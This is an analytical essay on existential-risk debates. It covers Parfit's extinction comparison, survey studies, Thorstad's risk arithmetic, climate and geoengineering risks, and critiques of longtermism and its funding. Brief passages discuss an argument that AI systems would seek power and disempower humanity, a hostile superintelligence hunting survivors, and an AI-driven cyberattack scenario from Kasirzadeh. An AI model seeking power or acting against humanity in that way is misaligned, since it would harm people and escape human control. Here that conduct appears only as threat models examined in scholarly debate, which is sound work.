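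The remark is also doubtful as history. Bostrom's list of disasters included smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, and that seems significant even as part of a very large total. It also included the Second World War, which produced the atomic bomb. In the same paper, Bostrom describes the first atomic test as the first existential risk that people created, so at least one of the disasters he called ripples changed the long-term prospects of the whole species.

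### What people answer when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. In further studies they compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% rather than 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

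Different groups read different versions. One version was about zebras instead of humans, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

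| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. Parfit was right about the public, but a few sentences about the future reversed the majority. The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who read the plain version. Including them barely changes the pattern. In Britain, the share would still rise from 19% with the plain version to 67% with the utopian one.

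Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. They suggest that more careful reflection might bring people closer to Parfit's view, since participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to share it. In a blog post about the results, Schubert (2019) adds that ordinary people's views on this may be "relatively unstable". Cremer and Kemp instead stress how much the answers depend on the wording.

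Both readings fit the data, but none of the versions reminded participants of the victims' suffering or described a mediocre future. Participants given the utopian version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to that loss and not to the happiness of future people. A fairer test of reflection would have participants think about both the victims and the future, and vary how good the future was.

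The people who put existential risk first hardly needed prompting. The 86% figure comes from only 28 people, but it is far above the British public's 23%, which suggests that people who join the field often start with an intuition that most of the public doesn't have.

Later research has confirmed that most people think extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants thought so in two American samples and one Chinese sample, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The study did not repeat Parfit's comparison, but the reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the people dying. So people do seem to care about more than the death toll, even if they don't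 think of these other concerns when comparing two catastrophes.

### People who are never born

Parfit's view depends heavily on whether it is a loss when people never come to exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Finneron-Burns defends a view of this kind, on which extinction can wrong people who suffer or die early, but not people who are never born. Extinction would then be somewhat worse than the 99% war, because more people would die and nobody could continue their projects, but the absence of future people would not in itself make it worse.

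The public seems undecided on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

Parfit returned to the question in his last essay, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). He imagines that everybody chooses to live for a thousand years, although this makes them unable to have children. They all get what they want, and then human history ends. On the strictest person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong, because the outcome is worse for no one. Parfit believed this outcome would probably be very much worse than a world with future people in it.

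His main argument against the strict view concerns a woman he calls Clare. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a good life but die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But having a child now is not worse for that child, who would otherwise never exist. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it also arises for whole societies. A cheap energy policy might cause floods and droughts that kill many people centuries later, but it would also change who meets whom and which children are born, so the victims would never have existed without it. If the policy is still wrong, an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone.

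These cases are a serious problem for the strict view, but they don't show that extinction is uniquely bad. Each of Clare's options results in one child, but a different one. Someone can think that if there are going to be future people, they should be the ones with better lives, and still deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Parfit thought cases with different numbers of people were harder.

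The opposite view, that each additional good life makes the world better, implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than billions of people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In 1984 he admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it and also solved the non-identity problem. By 2017 he thought a broader person-affecting principle might do both, but he left his essay on it unfinished.

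### Thorstad's arithmetic

Thorstad's objection in *High risk, low reward* works even if future lives count in full and expected value is the right guide to action. Suppose that each century of human life has the value v and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is then

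v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are:

- If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r.
- The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
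- The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

The value of cutting the risk by a given percentage doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less future to save. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century of human life whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A tenth of a century of life for the whole world is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical values Bostrom calculated.

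Thorstad shows that a future that gets better over time doesn't make reducing risk much more valuable while the risk stays high. If the risk is 20% per century, and the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one and the hundredth a hundred times, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century. If all centuries were equally valuable, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every one of them would be worth only five-ninths as much as this century.

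Reducing risk is worth far more if humanity is living through what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, as Ord estimates, and 0.01% per century after that. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 10,000 centuries' worth of value, including this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by one in sixty, so it is worth 10,000v/60, or about 167v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk.

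This calculation also gives a rough answer to Parfit's question. The table below assumes a steady population of eight billion with 80-year lifespans, and a quick recovery by the survivors of the 99% war. Every row except the top one counts a life that never begins as a loss.

| Assumption about the future | Loss of life from extinction compared with the 99% war |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 1.01 times |
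| Risk stays at one in six per century | About 6 times |
| Risk is one in six this century and 0.01% in later ones | About 10,000 times |
| Humanity survives for a billion years | About 13 million times |

Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99% of people. On these assumptions, that ratio would require humanity to have a future of about 80 million years. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to average about one in 14 million per century.

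### Will the risk fall?

The dangerous period would also have to be short. With a risk of 20% per century during that period and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 160v if the period lasts two centuries but only 3v if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. Spending a lot on survival makes sense if the danger lasts only for the weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

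Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that this is unlikely to reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people already has a reason to protect that 5%, so acting for everybody would make its reason to prevent extinction at most twenty times as strong. The risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,600 to get from one in six to 0.01%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument, using an economic model. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, much as rich countries have cleaned up some of their pollution. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger. Thorstad points out that most people who expect a catastrophe worry about new technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that could push an asteroid away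 from Earth might also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer the others to pay.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) agrees that dealing with individual risks won't secure a long future and thinks humanity would need "a real game-changer". Advanced AI might be one, if it could manage all the other dangers. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too large for his paper. The omission matters because Bostrom considers superintelligence both a great danger and a possible way out of the dangerous period.

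Defenders of the field can also reply that humanity may be able to reduce the risk. If the risk will either stay at one in six or fall permanently to 0.01%, raising the chance of the safer future by one percentage point would be worth about 100v. That supports Ord's emphasis on existential security, but it favors building lasting institutions over projects that only get humanity through the next few decades. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

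### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that risk will fall as the time-of-perils hypothesis predicts, a 10% cut in risk this century would still be worth about 1.8v in expectation, and over 90% of that value would come from the 1% chance that the hypothesis is true. Critics of expected-value reasoning call it fanaticism when small chances of enormous gains dominate decisions in this way.

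In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to give you a quadrillion happy days in return. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If your doubts are strong enough to outweigh a quadrillion days, he can promise more. Eventually, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, but almost everybody thinks it would be foolish to do so.

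The usual reply is that existential risks are unlike the mugger's promise because experts think they are fairly likely. Thorstad's paper cites a 2008 conference in Oxford whose participants gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for this century was 6%. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, answers to one version of that survey's question about extinction had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the risk is around 5%, wanting to reduce it is no more fanatical than wanting treatment for a disease with a 5% chance of killing you.

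This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the danger, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do, because a risk can be large while a particular project has almost no chance of reducing it. Parfit argued that people are wrong to ignore the tiny effects of their actions when many people act together, as with pollution. If a thousand researchers together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each lowers it by only one in a million on average, but their work is not a case of Pascal's mugging. The charge of fanaticism is much stronger when a whole project has only a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of making a difference.

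The estimates are also open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes a leading argument for high risk from AI, namely that machines with almost any goal will seek power because power is useful. He observes that money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. He thinks the argument's proponents have to show that AI systems would care so little about us that they would disempower humanity to get what they want. As part of his case, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognize the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do when acting on its own. Even if this argument for AI risk fails, others might succeed.

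The two defenses are in some tension. Defenders can answer the charge of fanaticism by arguing that present risk is high, but by Thorstad's arithmetic, preventing extinction has astronomical value only if the risk later becomes extremely low. Risk could be high now and extremely low later, but supporting both claims takes more evidence than supporting either alone.

Most people don't seem to reason about extinction by multiplying probabilities by values. In one of the American samples studied by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within the next hundred years was 5%, but participants thought it would have to be 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning lowered participants' median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5% but did not change how they ranked extinction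 against other problems. They may have failed to apply what they learned, or they may not accept that expected value should determine priorities.

### Survival without recovery

Like the longtermists who reject maxipok, MacAskill thinks survival is only part of what matters. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, he argues that even if humanity survives, it could easily miss most of what a very good future would offer. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and humanity, if it survives, can expect to achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%.

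The same point holds in Thorstad's models. With a risk of one in six this century, making every future century 10% better is worth five times as much as cutting this century's risk by 10%, whether or not the risk later falls. But such an improvement would probably be far harder to achieve, because it would have to last as long as humanity does. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can abandon good institutions. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make values and institutions much more durable than in the past, but that would help preserve bad ones as well as good ones.

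If the quality of the future matters this much, a disaster with survivors might also cause a permanent loss. Bostrom called it a "crunch" when people survive but can never develop into posthumans. Someone who doesn't share his hopes for posthumanity could still worry about a war that leaves survivors who never get beyond subsistence farming, or who live under the winning regime for the rest of history.

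Parfit's 99% war would leave 80 million people alive. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they never recover and that their future is then worth almost nothing. For somebody who cares mainly about the long-term future, most of the war's badness would come from that chance. Extinction would be about ten times worse than the war, even on assumptions that would make it 10,000 times worse if recovery were certain. The utopian version of Schubert and colleagues' question removed this uncertainty by telling participants that humanity would recover.

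Smaller disasters can have lasting effects too. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. He is probably right about the direct damage, but such a war could start a new arms race or end cooperation on other dangers. If it raised the chance of later extinction by one percentage point, by Parfit's reasoning that increase could matter more than all the deaths in the war.

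## Single hazards or fragile systems as the object of study

Cremer and Kemp criticize most of the field's major texts for looking for "the one hazard to kill them all". The texts pick a few hazards, usually asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and consider how each might cause human extinction. Researchers who take this approach will miss much of the danger if, for example, a regional nuclear war can make extinction more likely decades later without killing everyone itself.

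Critics object that the method rewards speculation. Scientists have a great deal of data on climate change, which limits the scenarios anyone can plausibly propose. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can yet rule out a scenario in which one kills everybody. AI may therefore rank higher partly because people know less about it. This is a fair concern about the quality of the estimates, although people can also miss a large danger when they know little about it.

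Cremer and Kemp would ask a different question: given the state of the world, how much does an event or process X raise the total probability of extinction, and by which plausible routes? In symbols, they want to know

P(extinction if X happens) − P(extinction if X does not happen)

An X that could never kill everyone by itself can still score high.

### Hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response

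To answer that question, they recommend the model that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses, which adds a fourth factor, response, to the hazard, vulnerability and exposure in the earthquake example. Suppose a drought ruins the wheat harvest in several exporting countries. A country that imports most of its bread is exposed, and it is vulnerable if its people are poor and its government is weak. The exporters respond by banning sales abroad to keep prices down at home. The ban turns the shortage into a famine in the importing country and may kill more people than the drought itself.

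Two papers from 2018 tried to bring this kind of thinking into the field. Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed examining global catastrophic risks by hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Avin and colleagues sorted disasters by the critical system they threaten, how the harm spreads around the world and the failure to prevent or limit it. In a pandemic, for example, the system is the human body, air travel spreads the harm, and the failure might be a slow vaccine program. Sorting disasters this way reveals overlaps that are hard to see in a list of hazards, such as the threat that both an eruption and a nuclear war pose to the food supply. Cremer and Kemp complain that these frameworks still leave out the dangers of the response.

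### Solar geoengineering by both methods

In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, first looked for ways the particles could directly cause a global catastrophe. They found possible changes in monsoon rains and vegetation, and ozone loss if someone chose the wrong particles, but nothing that seemed remotely capable of killing a tenth of humanity, though they could not rule out an unknown tipping point. A researcher compiling a list of hazards would probably leave geoengineering off it.

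They then asked what would happen if the spraying stopped. About half the particles would be gone after eight months, while the greenhouse gases would remain. If nobody restarted the spraying within several months, the masked warming would return over several years. Scientists call this rapid warming termination shock. One proposed threshold is warming of 0.3 °C per decade, which becomes possible once the particles mask about 0.6 °C. A program that masked several degrees would be far more dangerous.

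A nuclear war could stop the spraying by destroying aircraft, airfields and electronics. Survivors would face a nuclear winter and then rapid heating. A solar storm as large as the one in 1859 could also disable power grids, satellites and aviation for months. Cremer and Kemp list volcanic eruptions as another possible trigger. Tang and Kemp consider the danger from eruptions modest, and they attribute it mainly to the possibility that governments might disagree about how to adjust the spraying afterwards.

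Tang and Kemp cite a model in which the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. Estimates for an extreme solar storm run from 0.46% to 20.3% per decade. If these rates held for fifty years and the two events were independent, the chance of at least one would be between 38% and 80%. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a program lasting decades will run uninterrupted, though the range is too wide to be much use for planning, and not every war or storm would stop the spraying for long.

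*Climate change geoengineering and existential risk* argues that people overstate the risk of termination shock. Other critics point out that the big economies could afford to restart spraying even after losing 75% of their output. Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to act even when the benefits would clearly exceed the costs. For example, production of Covid-19 vaccines stayed low even though another three billion doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion.

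Tang and Kemp conclude that there is little point in asking whether geoengineering is a global catastrophic risk, because the answer depends on how much warming it masks and how well governments cooperate. A small, well-coordinated program would carry negligible risk, while a large one in a divided world could make any other catastrophe much worse. This is more useful than a yes or no because governments can use it to decide which versions to avoid.

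### Climate change as the test

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, don't offer a rival number. They argue that scientists have studied the worst outcomes too little for anyone to be confident about them, and they give four reasons for concern:

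- Climate change contributed to the fall of numerous past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- It could weaken food supplies, economies and governments at the same time, so that they fail together.
- It could prevent recovery from a separate catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

Their evidence includes an estimate that, in the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of those places already have unstable governments.

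Kemp and colleagues call something an "extinction threat" if it contributes plausibly and significantly to the total risk of extinction, so climate change could qualify without killing everyone by itself. They propose research on extreme long-term states of the Earth, on routes to mass death and on how damage cascades through fragile societies. "Integrated catastrophe assessments" would then consider the results alongside other global dangers. They also want the IPCC to produce a special report on catastrophic climate change, since none of its fourteen previous special reports was on that subject.

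Halstead (2022) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a report written as part of the research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead struggled to get the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change above 1 in 100,000. The report puts the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7 °C and the chance of 4 °C at around 5%. A runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than people could produce by burning all the recoverable fossil fuels.

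Halstead also considered indirect effects, mainly that failed harvests could lead to civil conflict and then to war between major powers. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was again about 1 in 100,000, and Halstead found it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. On this account, people who want to prevent such a war would do better to work on US-China relations than on emissions.

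| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk* | About 1 in 100 | Environmental existential risk |
| Ord | About 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe in the next century |
| Halstead, direct effects | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Extinction, over all time |
| Halstead, indirect effects | About 1 in 100,000 | Existential catastrophe |

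The estimates cover somewhat different things, but differences of up to a thousandfold suggest that nobody can measure this risk well. Halstead's direct estimate is better supported because it rests on physical limits and the Earth's past climates. The indirect estimate is much weaker, as Halstead admits, because almost no literature exists on several of its steps.

An analysis that follows a single chain of events can easily miss failures with a shared cause, which are what Kemp and colleagues mainly worry about. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but almost one time in ten if the same heat wave usually disables both. Kemp and colleagues haven't shown how common such shared failures would be, so their argument supports doing the research more than it supports any particular level of alarm.

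Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios but think that research and public debate already emphasize them too much, citing the frequent use of very-high-emissions scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting those scenarios is a poor measure of how much attention catastrophe receives. They are right about that, because a paper can assume extreme warming and still ignore war, famine and financial collapse.

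Economic models have a similar gap. Halstead relies on models that put the damage from 4 °C of warming at about 5% of world output, but acknowledges that they omit tipping points and conflict. *Risk tails should be prioritized to limit the probability of catastrophe* summarizes a report in which experts saw a meaningful probability of economic collapse between 3 °C and 4 °C. Economic collapse would still be far less severe than extinction, so both could be right about what they measure.

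### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

AI seems to suit the hazard method best, because in the usual story a single superintelligence does all the damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

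Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe, set in 2040, that no single AI system could have caused. Deepfakes have made people distrust the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

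On this view, misinformation, surveillance and job losses, which researchers often treat as a separate subject, become possible causes of an existential catastrophe. Oversight has to change too. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, and for accumulative risks a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also uses the distinction, compares such systemic risks to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank's decision caused.

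The argument is weakest at its last step, from worldwide disorder to permanent collapse. Past civilizations fell without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that the model is too complex to use, arguing that it shows what to monitor, such as critical thresholds and early signs of instability. But nobody yet knows where those thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh leaves finding them to later research.

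### Priorities, risk factors and survivors

Halstead has objected that the reasoning about cascades implies an implausible amount of existential risk. If climate change adds even a hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk through long chains of consequences, then badly priced water, neglected vaccines and poor monetary policy presumably do too. With enough such problems, existential catastrophe would be almost certain, and a world that fragile would hardly have survived this long.

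Adding the contributions together is a mistake, because contributions to the same disaster overlap. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and needs both a food crisis and a weak government. Fixing either one removes the whole 1%, so each contributes 1%, but the total is still 1%. Halstead's argument about priorities is stronger, because a diagram in which everything affects everything else doesn't show a donor which link is cheapest to break. Interactions can also reduce harm, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, since institutions sometimes absorb a shock before it spreads.

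Defenders of the field can also say that it already considers indirect effects. Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it raises existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling out such a war for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. That is more than one percentage point, which is more than most of the hazards on his list contribute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2022) reproduces a passage in which 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that MacAskill co-founded, likewise warns that climate change could worsen the threats from pandemics, AI and nuclear war.

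Ord's calculation for war is almost exactly the one Cremer and Kemp ask for, so the two sides agree more in principle than in practice. Cremer and Kemp still object to his distinction between direct risks and risk factors. They think nobody understands society well enough to draw it, and that risks classed as risk factors get less attention.

The best reason to keep distinguishing between hazards is that some are more likely than others to leave survivors. A famine that killed nine people in ten would leave 800 million alive, and it would ease as fewer people needed food. An engineered pathogen might keep spreading, and a hostile superintelligence could search for people in hiding. Food reserves and trusted governments would help in most disasters, but they might be useless against a hostile superintelligence. Someone who cares mainly about extinction therefore has to study particular hazards,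 however fragile the system is.

### What evidence would favor each method

The two methods suit different dangers. *Resilience* (2026) separates shocks that reach a system from outside, such as earthquakes, from breakdowns that emerge within it, and argues that they need very different models. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering politics, but the chance of a nuclear war depends on alliances, leaders and earlier crises. A list of hazards that gives each a fixed probability is therefore a poor way to assess the risk of nuclear war.

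Forecasting could test the methods on questions they both address. Before the next major harvest failure, systemic modelers could predict which countries will ban exports and where unrest will follow. If they regularly beat forecasters who look only at the size of the harvest, their longer causal chains would deserve more trust. Cremer and Kemp note that economists struggle to predict output even a year ahead. They use this to argue against confident claims about which disasters are existential, but it is also a reason to doubt detailed models of a global collapse.

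Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp calls states and empires "Goliaths" because they depend on domination. They grew where rulers could seize stored food such as grain, control the best weapons and keep people from leaving. As inequality rose, rival elites fought over the spoils, and corruption and overexpansion weakened the state. A drought, epidemic or invasion that the state might once have survived then brought it down.

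If Kemp is right, inequality is a common cause of many different collapses, which a list of hazards would miss. Kemp also questions whether collapse is always a catastrophe, because ordinary people were often better off without their rulers. He expects a global collapse today to be much worse, since people depend on distant suppliers and some states have nuclear weapons. But none of the earlier collapses threatened the whole species, so they are better evidence about how states fall than about how humanity might end.

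Past collapses may not show whether inequality makes states fragile. Cremer and Kemp cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that inequality within countries keeps rising until a state collapse, plague, revolution or mass war reduces it. If so, almost every state that lasted long enough would be unequal when it fell, whether or not inequality had weakened it. To find out whether it had, historians would have to compare more and less equal states that suffered similar droughts or epidemics, including states that survived.

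## Does concern for extinction come at the expense of people alive today?

The money and attention that go to existential-risk research could instead help people who are hungry or ill now. Critics make three complaints about this. The moral complaint is that longtermism permits sacrificing living people for future ones. The economic complaint is that it takes money from the poor, and the political complaint is that warnings about extinction distract the public and governments from harms that are already happening. Critics often offer evidence for one complaint as if it supported the others, but the moral complaint could be true without the economic one, or the reverse.

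### Sacrificing living people

Torres makes the moral complaint in two 2021 essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs and *Against longtermism* in Aeon. In the first, Torres imagines the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would lower the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point in a world where 10¹⁴ people could still be born. Since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ is one million, the buttons are equally valuable by the philosophers' own figures, and Torres says they would have to flip a coin. If any more people could be born, they would choose to lower the risk and let the million die.

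The example shows that strong longtermism allows letting people die who could have been saved, but not that it allows killing them. A city that builds a fire station instead of a clinic hasn't murdered the patients, but it may not burn down an existing clinic to make room for the station. However, someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject this distinction, and can then use the same arithmetic to justify killing.

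Balwit answers that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm. Many donate regularly or avoid meat to spare animals, and they have written at length about the dangers of fanaticism and of taking expected value too literally. Balwit adds that an autocrat could use almost any ideology as a cover. This is reassuring about current longtermists, but much less so about a future government that adopts the doctrine without their scruples. The limits on harm come from other moral beliefs that most longtermists also hold, so Torres's complaint holds for longtermism without those limits but not for many actual longtermists.

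Part of the dispute is about how Bostrom is quoted. He wrote that a collapse from which civilization could recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", and Torres presents this as callous. Balwit points out that in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply view both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

Another disputed passage comes from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher who later oversaw grants to the field. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres thinks this supports white supremacy. Balwit replies that Beckstead considers the lives equally valuable in themselves, and that other things are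 not equal, because donations do much more good in poor countries. While writing the thesis, Beckstead lived on about $20,000 a year and gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty.

Balwit is right about Beckstead's conduct, but the reasoning is troubling. It values saving people partly for how useful they will be to later generations, and that usefulness depends heavily on where they were born. On this view, the poor come first only because they are cheaper to save.

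### Crary on the causes of suffering

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that effective altruists and longtermists go wrong before they calculate anything. They try to compare outcomes impartially, as if from "the point of view of the universe", using general measures of well-being. Crary thinks this viewpoint hides injustice, because understanding why one group keeps dying younger than another requires knowing the group's history and the institutions that keep it poor. Philanthropists who ignore these things will relieve some suffering but leave its causes in place, and they may weaken political movements that could remove those causes.

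Climate change is Crary's main example. Ord and MacAskill discuss cleaner energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, all of which could work within the present economic system. Crary thinks serious action requires changing that system, and that Ord and MacAskill avoid saying so because the system made their donors rich.

Crary's argument applies to malaria nets as much as to superintelligence, so it also counts against the view of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer would like the movement to return to present suffering, and he doubts that we live at a uniquely important time. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the future as almost anything else, and would be worth doing even if it didn't.

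Some effective altruists reply that nothing stops them from evaluating social movements too. Crary answers that their method disqualifies them from seeing what people in those movements see. This claim is too strong, because a researcher who counts the deaths in a famine can also ask who owned the land and who exported the grain, and the answers will help predict what would prevent the next famine. More plausibly, funders who want measurable results will tend to choose vaccines over land reform, because the effects of a vaccine are easier to measure.

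Even that tendency has exceptions. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the earliest major funder of the American movement to legalize more housing, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It also funds campaigns that press companies to treat farm animals better. Both kinds of grants are meant to change institutions, though not the ones that made its donors wealthy.

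### What long-term work costs

Bostrom warned against frittering away resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer found this a harsh description of helping the global poor. If donors had taken Bostrom's advice, spending on global health should have collapsed, but it hasn't. The share of money that goes to long-term risks has varied a good deal, however.

In 2019, biosecurity, AI and other long-term risks received about 23% of the $416 million counted in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). The Breakthrough Institute's *Effective Altruism Isn’t Unworkably Longtermist or Anti-Institutionalist*, whose author runs a climate fund for effective altruists, called August 2022 "arguably EA's most longtermist moment". Even then, an estimate based on grant data put long-term projects at less than a third of the total. *Historical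 EA funding data*, a 2022 tally, found that 63% of the $2.6 billion recorded since 2012 had gone to global health. That figure leaves out grants on subjects such as criminal justice, which made up about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's giving.

The newest estimates, for 2025, come from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). They are rough, and Moore made them with help from an AI model.

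| Funders | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, about $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving, about $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% | Not listed |
| All except Coefficient Giving | 70% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while the total grew from $1.2 billion to $2 billion. Spending on these risks therefore rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million. About $500 million of the 2025 figure came from Coefficient Giving, whose grants for technical research on AI safety alone rose from $46 million to $157 million.

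Funding for global health is also growing quickly. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to the programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and forecasts that the 2026 total will approach or exceed $1 billion. The share of the movement's spending that goes to long-term causes may well fall in 2026, but this could be temporary, since Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge.

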